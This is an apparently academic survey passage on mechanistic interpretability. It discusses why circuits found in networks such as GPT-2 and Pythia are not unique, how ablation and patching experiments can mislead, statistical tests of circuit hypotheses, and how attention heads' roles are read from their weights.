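In a small enough network, it is possible to count the mechanisms that would match its behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Up to a modest depth, there are 56 such formulas, all with the same outputs.

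Of all the circuits in the network, 85 gave the right answer on all the validation data when run alone, with everything else removed. A valid interpretation of one of these circuits assigns each neuron a logic gate that fits both the neuron's activations and the gates assigned to the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

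They also worked in the opposite direction. They wrote down two candidate formulas and searched for neurons that could stand for the formulas' intermediate steps. The test was stricter than matching outputs, because it was an interchange intervention: set the neurons to the values they have on another input, and check that the output changes as the formula predicts. They found 159 placements that passed every such test, and both formulas had some. (With flexible enough mappings, even randomly initialised networks can pass tests of this kind.)

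As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting from formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

These totals need careful interpretation. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR is also among the simplest behaviours a network could have, since four lines describe it completely. Fewer explanations should fit a richer behaviour, and when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, then levelled off once the networks computed around four gates.

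The number of valid explanations still didn't fall to one, and the problem wasn't confined to logic gates. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The experiments can't show how many explanations a language model has, but they do mean that researchers have to argue that an explanation is unique rather than assume it.

### Many circuits in GPT-2

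Finding two very different circuits for the same task is enough to show that the circuit isn't unique, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that pick the right name in the indirect object task when all edges outside the circuit are set to zero. They repeated the search, penalising each new circuit for reusing edges from an earlier one.

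Two of the circuits found for the same task have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both pick the right name every time, but they share only 96 edges, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Their *overlap*, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit, is 4.1%. Over 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had only 11 edges in common. Dropping the penalty and varying only the random starting point raised that to 20. Pairs of circuits for other tasks overlapped by between 5% and 11%.

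The smallest circuit Chen and colleagues could find also had just three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of attention head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, it picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

This result is odd because Wang and colleagues had listed head 10.7 among the heads that lower the logit of the right answer. The head lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to, which in the whole model is mostly "Mary". In the three-edge circuit, it receives no query or key input, so it spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit probably favours "Mary" because "John" appears twice and "Mary" only once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more.

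If that is right, the smallest circuit gets the answer through a shortcut that the whole model doesn't use, with a head that normally works in the other direction. This is a serious problem for the idea that simplicity can break ties, because a search that rewards right answers and few edges will favour shortcuts wherever the network's parts allow them.

The intact model doesn't seem to use the three-edge circuit, which weakens the conclusion in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that the many circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Running each circuit alone shows that it can do the task, not that the intact model uses it. The experiments do establish that accuracy, a small number of edges and a good score under zero ablation don't single out one circuit.

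Requiring a stricter match makes circuits more alike, but they can still differ in most of their edges. Chen and colleagues compared two goals using another search method, Edge Pruning. When they rewarded circuits for picking the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6%. The lowest overlap rose to 34% when they rewarded circuits for matching the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. They suspect that the extra shared edges serve outputs unrelated to the task.

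The search method affects which components end up in a circuit at least as much as the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five newer models, keeping the highest-scoring tenth of the attention heads and MLP layers for each prompt. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

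### Different circuits, one computation

Two lists of edges can differ and still describe the same process. If a signal can travel from one head to another by several routes, a search has to keep only some of them, and tiny differences in the data may determine which ones it keeps.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, make the best case for this. They studied a copying task: after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency, from rare words to common ones, plus a mixed control. The rule was the same in every condition. With three fresh samples for each condition in each of five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits. (Pythia is a family of open language models, and these ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.)

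In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, which made them look specialised, but the gap was small. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands, so most of the variation came from rerunning the search on a new sample.

The edges found in only one condition were not specialised for it either. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that all five conditions shared, added those unique to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. The other conditions gained 81–97% as much as the one the added edges came from. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

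The threshold of "at least three" conditions matters because edges found in all five recovered only 14% of the performance in the largest model. A search can take a slightly different route each time, so hardly any edge appears every time, even if the circuits have much in common. The 11 edges common to 20 circuits in GPT-2 are also a strict intersection, so they may understate how much those circuits share.

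Testing nodes instead of edges can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete, because it leaves connections outside the circuit active. For the core shared by all five conditions, testing nodes raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

The transfer results alone don't show that there is one mechanism. In the two-pathway network, {A} and {B} would transfer perfectly to each other's test inputs, since both produce the right output on all of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task where a cue at the start of the prompt selects one of two rules, copying from the prompt or looking up a memorised answer. The edges specific to one rule were of no use for the other. But the two rules give different answers, so the check shows that the method can separate two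 behaviours, not that it could separate two ways of producing the same behaviour.

The model's components provide better support. In the largest model, 25 heads attend from the last token directly to the token that the model should copy, as the known copying mechanism requires. All 25 belong to the core that the five conditions share. Unlike the accuracy scores, this structural evidence bears on how the model produces the answer.

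So the reply is right that two different circuits don't prove there are two mechanisms, but it doesn't refute the original argument. A single extracted circuit is still one of many that would have passed the same test, and its individual edges may depend more on the search than on the model. Determining whether the alternatives perform the same computation requires evidence beyond their outputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish an unstable search from real redundancy in the model, and note that only ablating several circuits would give specific evidence of redundancy.

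### Comparing circuits

Deciding whether two circuits are the same is also difficult, as Sheng and Fu's work on formal proofs shows. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For example, given proofs of $p$ and of $q$ and the goal "$p$ and $q$", the model should output the command that combines the two proofs. The rules are fixed, while names and irrelevant premises vary at random, so surface wording shouldn't account for differences between circuits.

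Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary transformer with a version in which training held 75% of the weights at zero. On problems that both solved, the overlap between their ten top-ranked attention heads was 0.67 when a fixed rule broke ties in the ranking and 0.03 when ties were broken at random.

An overlap score means little without a random baseline. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. Extracting a circuit twice from the *same* network gave 0.78 to 0.80, but random circuits of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

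These two networks were trained separately and may really work differently, so the low overlap is weaker evidence of ties than two circuits in one copy of GPT-2. But it does show that whether "these models share a circuit" is true can depend on a sorting rule.

Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. A claim about a circuit's size can therefore be more reliable than a claim about which parts are in it. Sheng and Fu also ask researchers to report the tie-breaking rule, the random baseline and the level at which they compared circuits.

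### Agreement that ends with the test inputs

Explanations that agree on every test input may disagree on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified a model as an interpretability researcher might, then tested the simplified model on unfamiliar inputs.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in strings such as "( [ ] { } )", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict the right closing bracket, the second layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. A common way to study such a layer is to compress its queries and keys to the few dimensions in which they vary most. The researchers did this, put the compressed version back into the model and compared the modified model's predictions with the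 original's.

A model simplified to four dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. Anyone who had relied on the simplified model would have concluded that the original generalises worse than it does.

Another simplification, which made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model on new arrangements as well as familiar ones, but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% right. A researcher could have taken it for the model's algorithm and expected fewer mistakes than the model makes.

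These results come from simplified attention heads, not circuits with the rest of the network ablated, so they apply to circuits only by analogy. But the reason for the failure is general. The compression kept whatever varied most on the sample used to fit it. A circuit search similarly keeps whatever matters on its sample, so it can drop a component that the model needs only on other inputs. Testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose some false explanations if the explanations differ on those inputs, but it can't separate {A} from {B}, which agree on every input.

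### Whether uniqueness matters

Even a realist about mechanisms needs evidence that rules out rival circuits before claiming that a particular circuit is the true mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls identifiability a precondition for such claims. Realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can tell which. That may well be true, and in the two-pathway network both nodes do in fact copy the input, but it does not remove the need for identifiability.

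Pragmatists question whether there is anything to fix. Joshi and colleagues connect their attitude with *constructive empiricism*, the view that a good theory must get the observable facts right but need not truly describe what lies behind them. A researcher could use a circuit to predict and control a model without claiming that the model "really" works that way. Méloux and colleagues take this option seriously. They point out that physicists don't have to choose between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

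If two circuits led to the same predictions for every input and intervention that anyone cared about, researchers could choose between them for convenience. There is therefore no reason to demand a unique circuit for its own sake. Many of the circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia may differ in ways that never matter to anyone.

The two formulations of mechanics agree everywhere, but rival circuits have usually been compared only on one set of prompts, with one way of ablating the rest of the network. The pragmatist wants to control the network, which requires intervening on it. Suppose an engineer trusts the circuit {A}, which has a perfect faithfulness score, and deletes $A$ to stop the network from ever outputting 1. The output does not change, because $B$ is still copying the input.

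## Removing components to see what the behaviour depends on

The engineer who deleted $A$ would have learned more by deleting $B$ as well. Any single ablation can mislead, so the case that a model depends on a circuit needs several experiments:

1. Ablate each component of the circuit on its own and record how far the score falls.
2. Ablate groups of components, especially ones with the same supposed role, because one may cover for another.
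3. Ablate the whole circuit to find out whether the rest of the network can do the task without it.
4. Patch in both directions, copying activations from a corrupted run into a clean run and from a clean run into a corrupted one.
5. Ablate random sets of the same size to find out how much damage any removal of that size does.
6. Test the damaged network on unrelated tasks to find out whether it has lost one ability or most of them.

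A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if ablating it makes the behaviour fail. A set of components is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. Faithfulness tests measure sufficiency. Both properties come in degrees and depend on the prompts and the replacement activations.

### Removal, recovery and random sets

A model may lose a behaviour after an ablation simply because the ablation broke the model. Patching may identify a head that can change the output even though the model would manage without it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) therefore scores ablation and patching together.

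Researchers gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured its preference between two arbitrary words, "various" and "successful". The preference shifted when a string had 150 Bs and 50 Cs instead of the reverse. When all the Bs came first, ablating a single head removed 91% of this shift. Patching in the head's average output from the opposite kind of string reproduced almost all of the shift, with a score of 0.97 where 1 is a perfect match. Random heads from the same layer scored below 0.05 on both measures. With the Cs first, the effect was spread across more heads, and ablating 12 of them removed only 66% of it.

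Such a recovery score is weaker evidence than sufficiency, because all the other heads keep running while the researcher patches the chosen ones.

Li and colleagues then tested whether heads chosen on these artificial strings matter for ordinary language. They picked eight heads using symbolic prompts with yes/no answers, then ablated them while the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open", and judged whether one state had more support than another. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. As a baseline for judging that drop, they also ablated random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

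Some random controls are easier to beat than others. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to prune GPT-2 small down to circuits and tested it on seven behaviours not used in its training. On a scale where the whole model scores 1 and a model with every edge cut scores 0, ablating the circuits left scores between −0.05 and 0.04, so the behaviours collapsed. Random subgraphs of the same size, used in place of the circuits, all scored 0.00. But the circuits had only 480 to 1,175 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges. A random selection that small probably contains few complete paths from input to output, so it would fail at almost any task. A fairer control would be built from complete paths.

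### Double dissociation

Khadka calls the comparison with random subgraphs a test of "specificity". The word can also mean that the damage is confined to the task in question.

If ablating a circuit ruins the indirect object task but leaves the greater-than task intact, the result is a *single dissociation*. It may only mean that the indirect object task is more fragile, so that any damage of this size would have impaired it first. In a *double dissociation*, ablating a second circuit ruins the greater-than task but leaves the indirect object task intact. Fragility can't explain both results, since each task survives damage that ruins the other. Neuropsychologists reason in the same way about patients with different brain injuries.

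Ablations that harm one task without harming others may be uncommon in language models. Li and Subramani's circuits for different tasks shared many components, so ablating the circuit for one task would probably harm others too. That wouldn't refute a circuit claim, because two tasks can share a step, but it would rule out describing the shared components as specific to one task.

### AND gates and OR gates

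Whether an experiment can detect a component depends on how that component combines with others. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three cases. In an AND gate, the receiving component is active only if all its inputs are. In an OR gate, one active input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately to a sum.

They built a tiny transformer in AND, OR and ADDER versions. In each version, two attention heads feed one component. Each head outputs 1 normally and 0 when ablated, except in the ADDER version, where one head normally outputs 1.5. The component receives the sum of the two heads' outputs, $x$, and computes $\max(0, x-1)$ for AND, $1-\max(0, 1-x)$ for OR and $\max(0,x)$ for ADDER. This gives the following outputs.

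| Gate | Clean run | One input removed | Corrupted run | One input restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 |

Corrupting one input of a clean run (*noising*) reveals both inputs of the AND gate, because either change takes the output from 1 to 0. It reveals neither input of the OR gate, because the other input is enough to keep the output at 1. Restoring one input in a corrupted run (*denoising*) reveals both inputs of the OR gate, since either can bring the output back to 1, but neither input of the AND gate, which needs both. Only the ADDER gate's inputs show up in both experiments.

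Most automatic circuit searches use noising alone, so they have trouble with OR gates. A search that removes edges one at a time will discard the first input it tests of an OR gate, because removing that input changes nothing. The second input then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. Which input ends up in the circuit depends only on the order of the search. EAP misses both inputs because it estimates each edge's effect with all the others intact.

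A search by noising can therefore drop a pathway, as {A} omits $B$, without losing faithfulness. To find out how much this matters, Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on three tasks, using either noising alone or both methods together. Removing a circuit found by the combined search did more damage to the model than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The two kinds of circuit had similar faithfulness scores except when the search used EAP, so in most cases a faithfulness test would not have revealed the difference.

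OR gates also help to explain why repeated searches return different circuits. Chen and colleagues counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed over 30 random seeds. For indirect-object circuits of 5,000 edges found by Edge Pruning, pairs disagreed on an average of about 510 more edges with noising alone than with both methods. For EAP, which tends to miss OR gates entirely, the difference was only about 15 edges.

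Comparing the two searches also lets us label the edges by gate type. An edge that only noising finds should belong to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds to an OR gate, and one that both find to an ADDER gate. To check the labels on the indirect object task, Chen and colleagues removed either one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did very little damage. For ADDER gates, removing a second edge did clearly more damage.

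This is encouraging, but some agreement was to be expected because the labels came from similar interventions. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges will get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues simply assume that equal sizes are right.

The inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same role in the published indirect object circuit, while the inputs to AND gates mostly came from heads with different roles. This supports ablating same-role heads together, because they are the most likely to substitute for one another.

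### Three strict tests of six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used statistical tests instead of informal judgement to decide how much damage is enough to show that a model depends on a circuit. Each test begins with a *null hypothesis*, a default assumption that researchers keep unless the data contradict it. In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data give no good reason to reject the hypothesis.

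The *equivalence* test compares the circuit with the whole model on each prompt. Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score minus the model's. The null hypothesis is

$$\Big|\,P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\,\Big|<0.1,$$

which means that the circuit outscores the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. This is a demanding standard, because it ignores margins. A circuit that was worse than the model by a thousandth of a logit on every prompt would fail.

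The *independence* test removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that this score is unrelated to the whole model's score on the same prompt, as it should be if the circuit alone produces the behaviour. Shi and colleagues measure dependence with a statistic that can also detect nonlinear relationships. They then shuffle the whole model's scores among the prompts many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.

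The *minimality* test removes each edge of the circuit and records the average change in score. As a baseline for a negligible change, it adds a random path from input to output to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records the change, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times depending on the circuit. This assumes that the added paths are irrelevant to the task. The null hypothesis for each of the circuit's own edges is that removing it has a bigger effect than removing at least 90% of the random ones. The circuit fails if the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, after a correction for testing many edges.

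Shi and colleagues tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models. Those four are the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring, indirect object and greater-than circuits. The percentages in the table are the share of prompts on which the circuit outscored the model. The $p$-values are the probability of finding at least as much dependence by chance.

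| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of "x" | pass (same outputs) | pass ($p$ = 1.00) | pass |
| Compiled: reversing a sequence | pass (same outputs) | pass ($p$ = 1.00) | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass ($p$ = 0.67) | pass |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail ($p$ = 0.01) | pass |
| Indirect object | fail (24%) | fail ($p$ = 0.01) | fail |
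| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail ($p$ = 0.00) | fail |

The compiled circuits are known to be correct, so their results suggest that the tests don't reject good circuits. The docstring circuit's one pass is doubtful because Shi and colleagues call the circuit minimal in their main text but write in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones.

The induction circuit comes from a two-layer attention-only transformer and the docstring circuit from a four-layer one, while the two circuits that fail every test come from GPT-2 small. Small models may have tidier circuits, or tidy circuits may be easier to find in them.

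A circuit can pass because the sample is too small or noisy to reject the null hypothesis, so a pass is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

Circuits can also fail the minimality test in quite different ways. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges could be removed without making it less faithful, but only about 20% of the indirect object circuit's could. The indirect object circuit's faithfulness went up and down as more edges were removed, probably because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

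### Comparing circuits with random ones

Almost no circuit from a trained model meets the ideal, so Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests, which only require a circuit to beat random circuits. They built each random circuit by adding complete paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size.

In the *sufficiency* test, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges. The circuits therefore reproduce the model's behaviour better than much larger random selections of edges, although they do not reproduce it fully.

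The test of *partial necessity* compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from its complement. When the random circuits could include any of the model's edges, removing the other three circuits still did clearly more damage, but removing the docstring circuit did not. The second comparison is harder to pass because a random circuit may include some of the important edges.

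### When other components compensate

If ablating a component barely changes the output, either the component did little or something else made up for its loss. To distinguish these cases, researchers compare the component's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the logit of the right answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the component and let everything downstream respond.

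Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the component's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

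Later layers can make up for much of an ablation's effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the favoured token's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, and restored about 70% of the lost logit there.

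Wang and colleagues had seen backup heads take over in the indirect object circuit and suspected that the cause was *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues saw similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

The MLP layers' response isn't repair in the ordinary sense. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the 0.7 as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the first one's function. This happens in the indirect object task. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablating three Name Mover Heads to two "Negative Heads", which lower the logits of names.

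Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text rather than narrow tasks, in models from several families. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the right token's logit rose after they ablated a head that supported it.

They even found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no other head or MLP layer reads the output. The cause is layer normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The new factor $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, and everything that remains is scaled up:

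$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the correct token has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02\times15-1.02\times0.5=-0.21$. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

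Layers may also respond to each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output in five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, while cancelling it often made the next layer push in the direction of the missing output.

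In such models, ablating a layer also changes the correction that would have followed, so the total effect includes both the loss of the layer and the change in the correction. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so something else must account for its self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda are fairly reassuring about how much self-repair damages circuit research. Deciding which components belong in a circuit doesn't require the exact size of each effect, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they stay at the top even with a large fractional error. Ablation could still misclassify components near the cut-off, along with any whose removal the model fully compensates for on a particular task. It makes sense to report direct effects next to total effects, and to ablate likely substitutes together. Ablation alone isn't enough reason to dismiss a component with a large direct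 effect and no total effect.

### Damage from unnatural activations

Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, by breaking the model even though the component contributed little. Any replacement value can do this, not only zero, because it may put the network in a state that no real input could produce.

Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing activations with zeros, because this can change the size of the residual stream more than other replacements do. For one head in Pythia-160M, they compared the scaling factor before and after ablation on the tokens where the head mattered most. The factor shrank on 91% of tokens when the replacement came from other text, on 99% when it was an average, and on 100% when it was zero. They suggest holding the scaling factor fixed during the ablation, or changing only one path out of a component instead of its whole output.

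Activations taken from another prompt can also make a model malfunction. When Shi and colleagues took replacement values from corrupted prompts, removing the indirect object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model. The likely reason is that a model with every edge corrupted is processing the corrupted prompt, which is an ordinary input, whereas a model with only its circuit corrupted receives a mixture of two prompts. The anomaly disappeared when they used zeros, so neither kind of replacement is always safer. If a component matters under several kinds of replacement and random sets of the same size don't, malfunction becomes a much less likely explanation.

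### Removing transistors from a chip

If all of these problems were solved, an experimenter could remove any part cleanly, with no noise, and observe exactly what failed. Jonas and Kording (2017) had nearly these conditions in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, to test whether methods from neuroscience could explain a system that engineers already understand completely.

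*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment that removed a chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games, and some of these transistors were necessary for only one game. By the logic of double dissociation, the chip would seem to have some transistors specific to *Donkey Kong* and others specific to *Space Invaders*.

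The chip has no transistors dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. Its transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, which any program can use. A transistor looks specific to *Donkey Kong* if that is the only one of the three games that needs the transistor's operation while starting up, but a fourth game might need it too. The result correctly identifies which parts each game depends on and would pass every control in the list of six experiments, but it gives almost no idea of how the chip works.

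The comparison is somewhat unfair to circuit research. Starting a video game involves many operations, whereas researchers choose tasks like indirect object identification because they are narrow. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have told them more if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. But even the indirect object task involves several steps, including noticing a repeated name and copying another. An ablation that ruins the answer doesn't reveal which step failed.

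An engineer would instead explain that one group of transistors in the chip takes in two binary digits and outputs their sum and a carry, and that larger groups combine these adders to handle longer numbers. One standard Jonas and Kording consider is that we understand a part when we can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them well enough to build a replacement.

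## Working out what each component computes

A description of what an attention head computes has to cover both where the head reads and what it writes. Mechanistic Validity's *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition* treats these as two questions whose answers can be tested independently, and researchers can work on either without computing a faithfulness score.

### Reading a head from its weights

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to get, since a researcher only has to run the model on some sentences and look at where the head attends. But they can mislead in two ways. A head can attend strongly to a token and still write almost nothing, if $W_{OV}x_j$ is small. And $x_j$ may hold much more than the word. From the pattern alone, S-Inhibition Heads might seem to copy the second "John", but according to the published account they read the repetition signal stored at that position.

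To see what a head can do with each token, Elhage and colleagues multiply its matrices by the ones at the two ends of the model. $W_E$ turns a token into its starting vector, and $W_U$ turns a final vector into logits. This gives two tables,

$$W_E^\top W_{QK}W_E \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E,$$

each with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the first table is the attention score between two tokens. An entry in the second is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, so researchers need summary statistics.

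The diagonal of the second table shows how attending to a token changes that token's own logit, so researchers can use it to detect copying. Elhage and colleagues mostly used eigenvalues instead. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

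The statistic isn't conclusive. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ -3 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix that maps a head's input tokens to output logits can have eigenvalues of 1 and 2, both positive, even if the second token lowers its own logit by 1. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, which holds each token's effect on its own logit, so positive eigenvalues only show that the head copies on average.

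The tables can also be used to predict the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The current word, "in" or "at", affects how strongly the head attends to "keep", but what the head writes depends only on "keep". So if it raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", it must also raise "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the expanded weights, though a good faithfulness score would give no reason to look for them.

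In deeper models the tables are only an idealisation, because a late head reads vectors that many earlier components have already changed.

### How one head feeds another

An earlier head can influence a later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. In the indirect object circuit, S-Inhibition Heads receive the repetition signal by V-composition and redirect the Name Mover Heads by Q-composition.

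Because every component adds to the same residual stream, the connection between two heads is also given by a matrix product. For Q-composition, this product is the transpose of the first head's OV matrix times the second head's QK matrix. A large product means the second head's attention is sensitive to what the first head writes.

*Copy Suppression* applies this to the heads in GPT-2 small that respond to the Name Movers. The product predicts that when a Name Mover copies a name, the Negative Heads will attend to that name more and the backup heads will attend to it less. Ablating the Name Movers would then make the Negative Heads stop suppressing the name and the backup heads start copying it, which would explain why both kinds of head help to repair the damage.

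The researchers then removed the part of a Name Mover's output that raises the logit of the right name from what the later heads received. Most of the backup heads hardly changed, so some other part of the output must control them. The product of the weights had correctly given the direction of the effect, but which part of the signal mattered could not be worked out from it.

### Testing a role by deleting everything else

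*Copy Suppression* mainly studies head 10.7, the Negative Head from the three-edge circuit. It is strange for training to produce a head that works against the right answer, so McDougall and colleagues examined what the head does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this *copy suppression*.

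Both halves of this role are visible in the weights. The researchers computed the two tables with one change. They passed each token's vector through the first MLP layer, because later heads in GPT-2 small mostly receive tokens in that form.

- *Writing.* For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most when the head attended to it.
- *Reading.* They gave the head a query that stands for "the model is about to predict this token". For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best-matching token was the same token.

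McDougall and colleagues also tested whether the head attends to tokens that resemble the current one, which could explain the second result because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. When they used the current token as the query instead of the predicted one, the match was much weaker.

They then deleted everything in the head that didn't fit the description. From each token's contribution, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They also replaced the contributions of all earlier tokens with averages, except for the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. To measure what survived, they compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

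$$\text{effect explained} = 1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{role only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head ablated}}},$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model. The stripped-down head retained 76.9% of the effect. In the hundredth of cases where ablating the head did the most damage, it retained 88.1%.

The researchers kept only the part of the head's behaviour that their description covers and deleted the rest, so the result bears directly on the head's role. A faithfulness test is similar, but it keeps a list of components without restricting what they compute.

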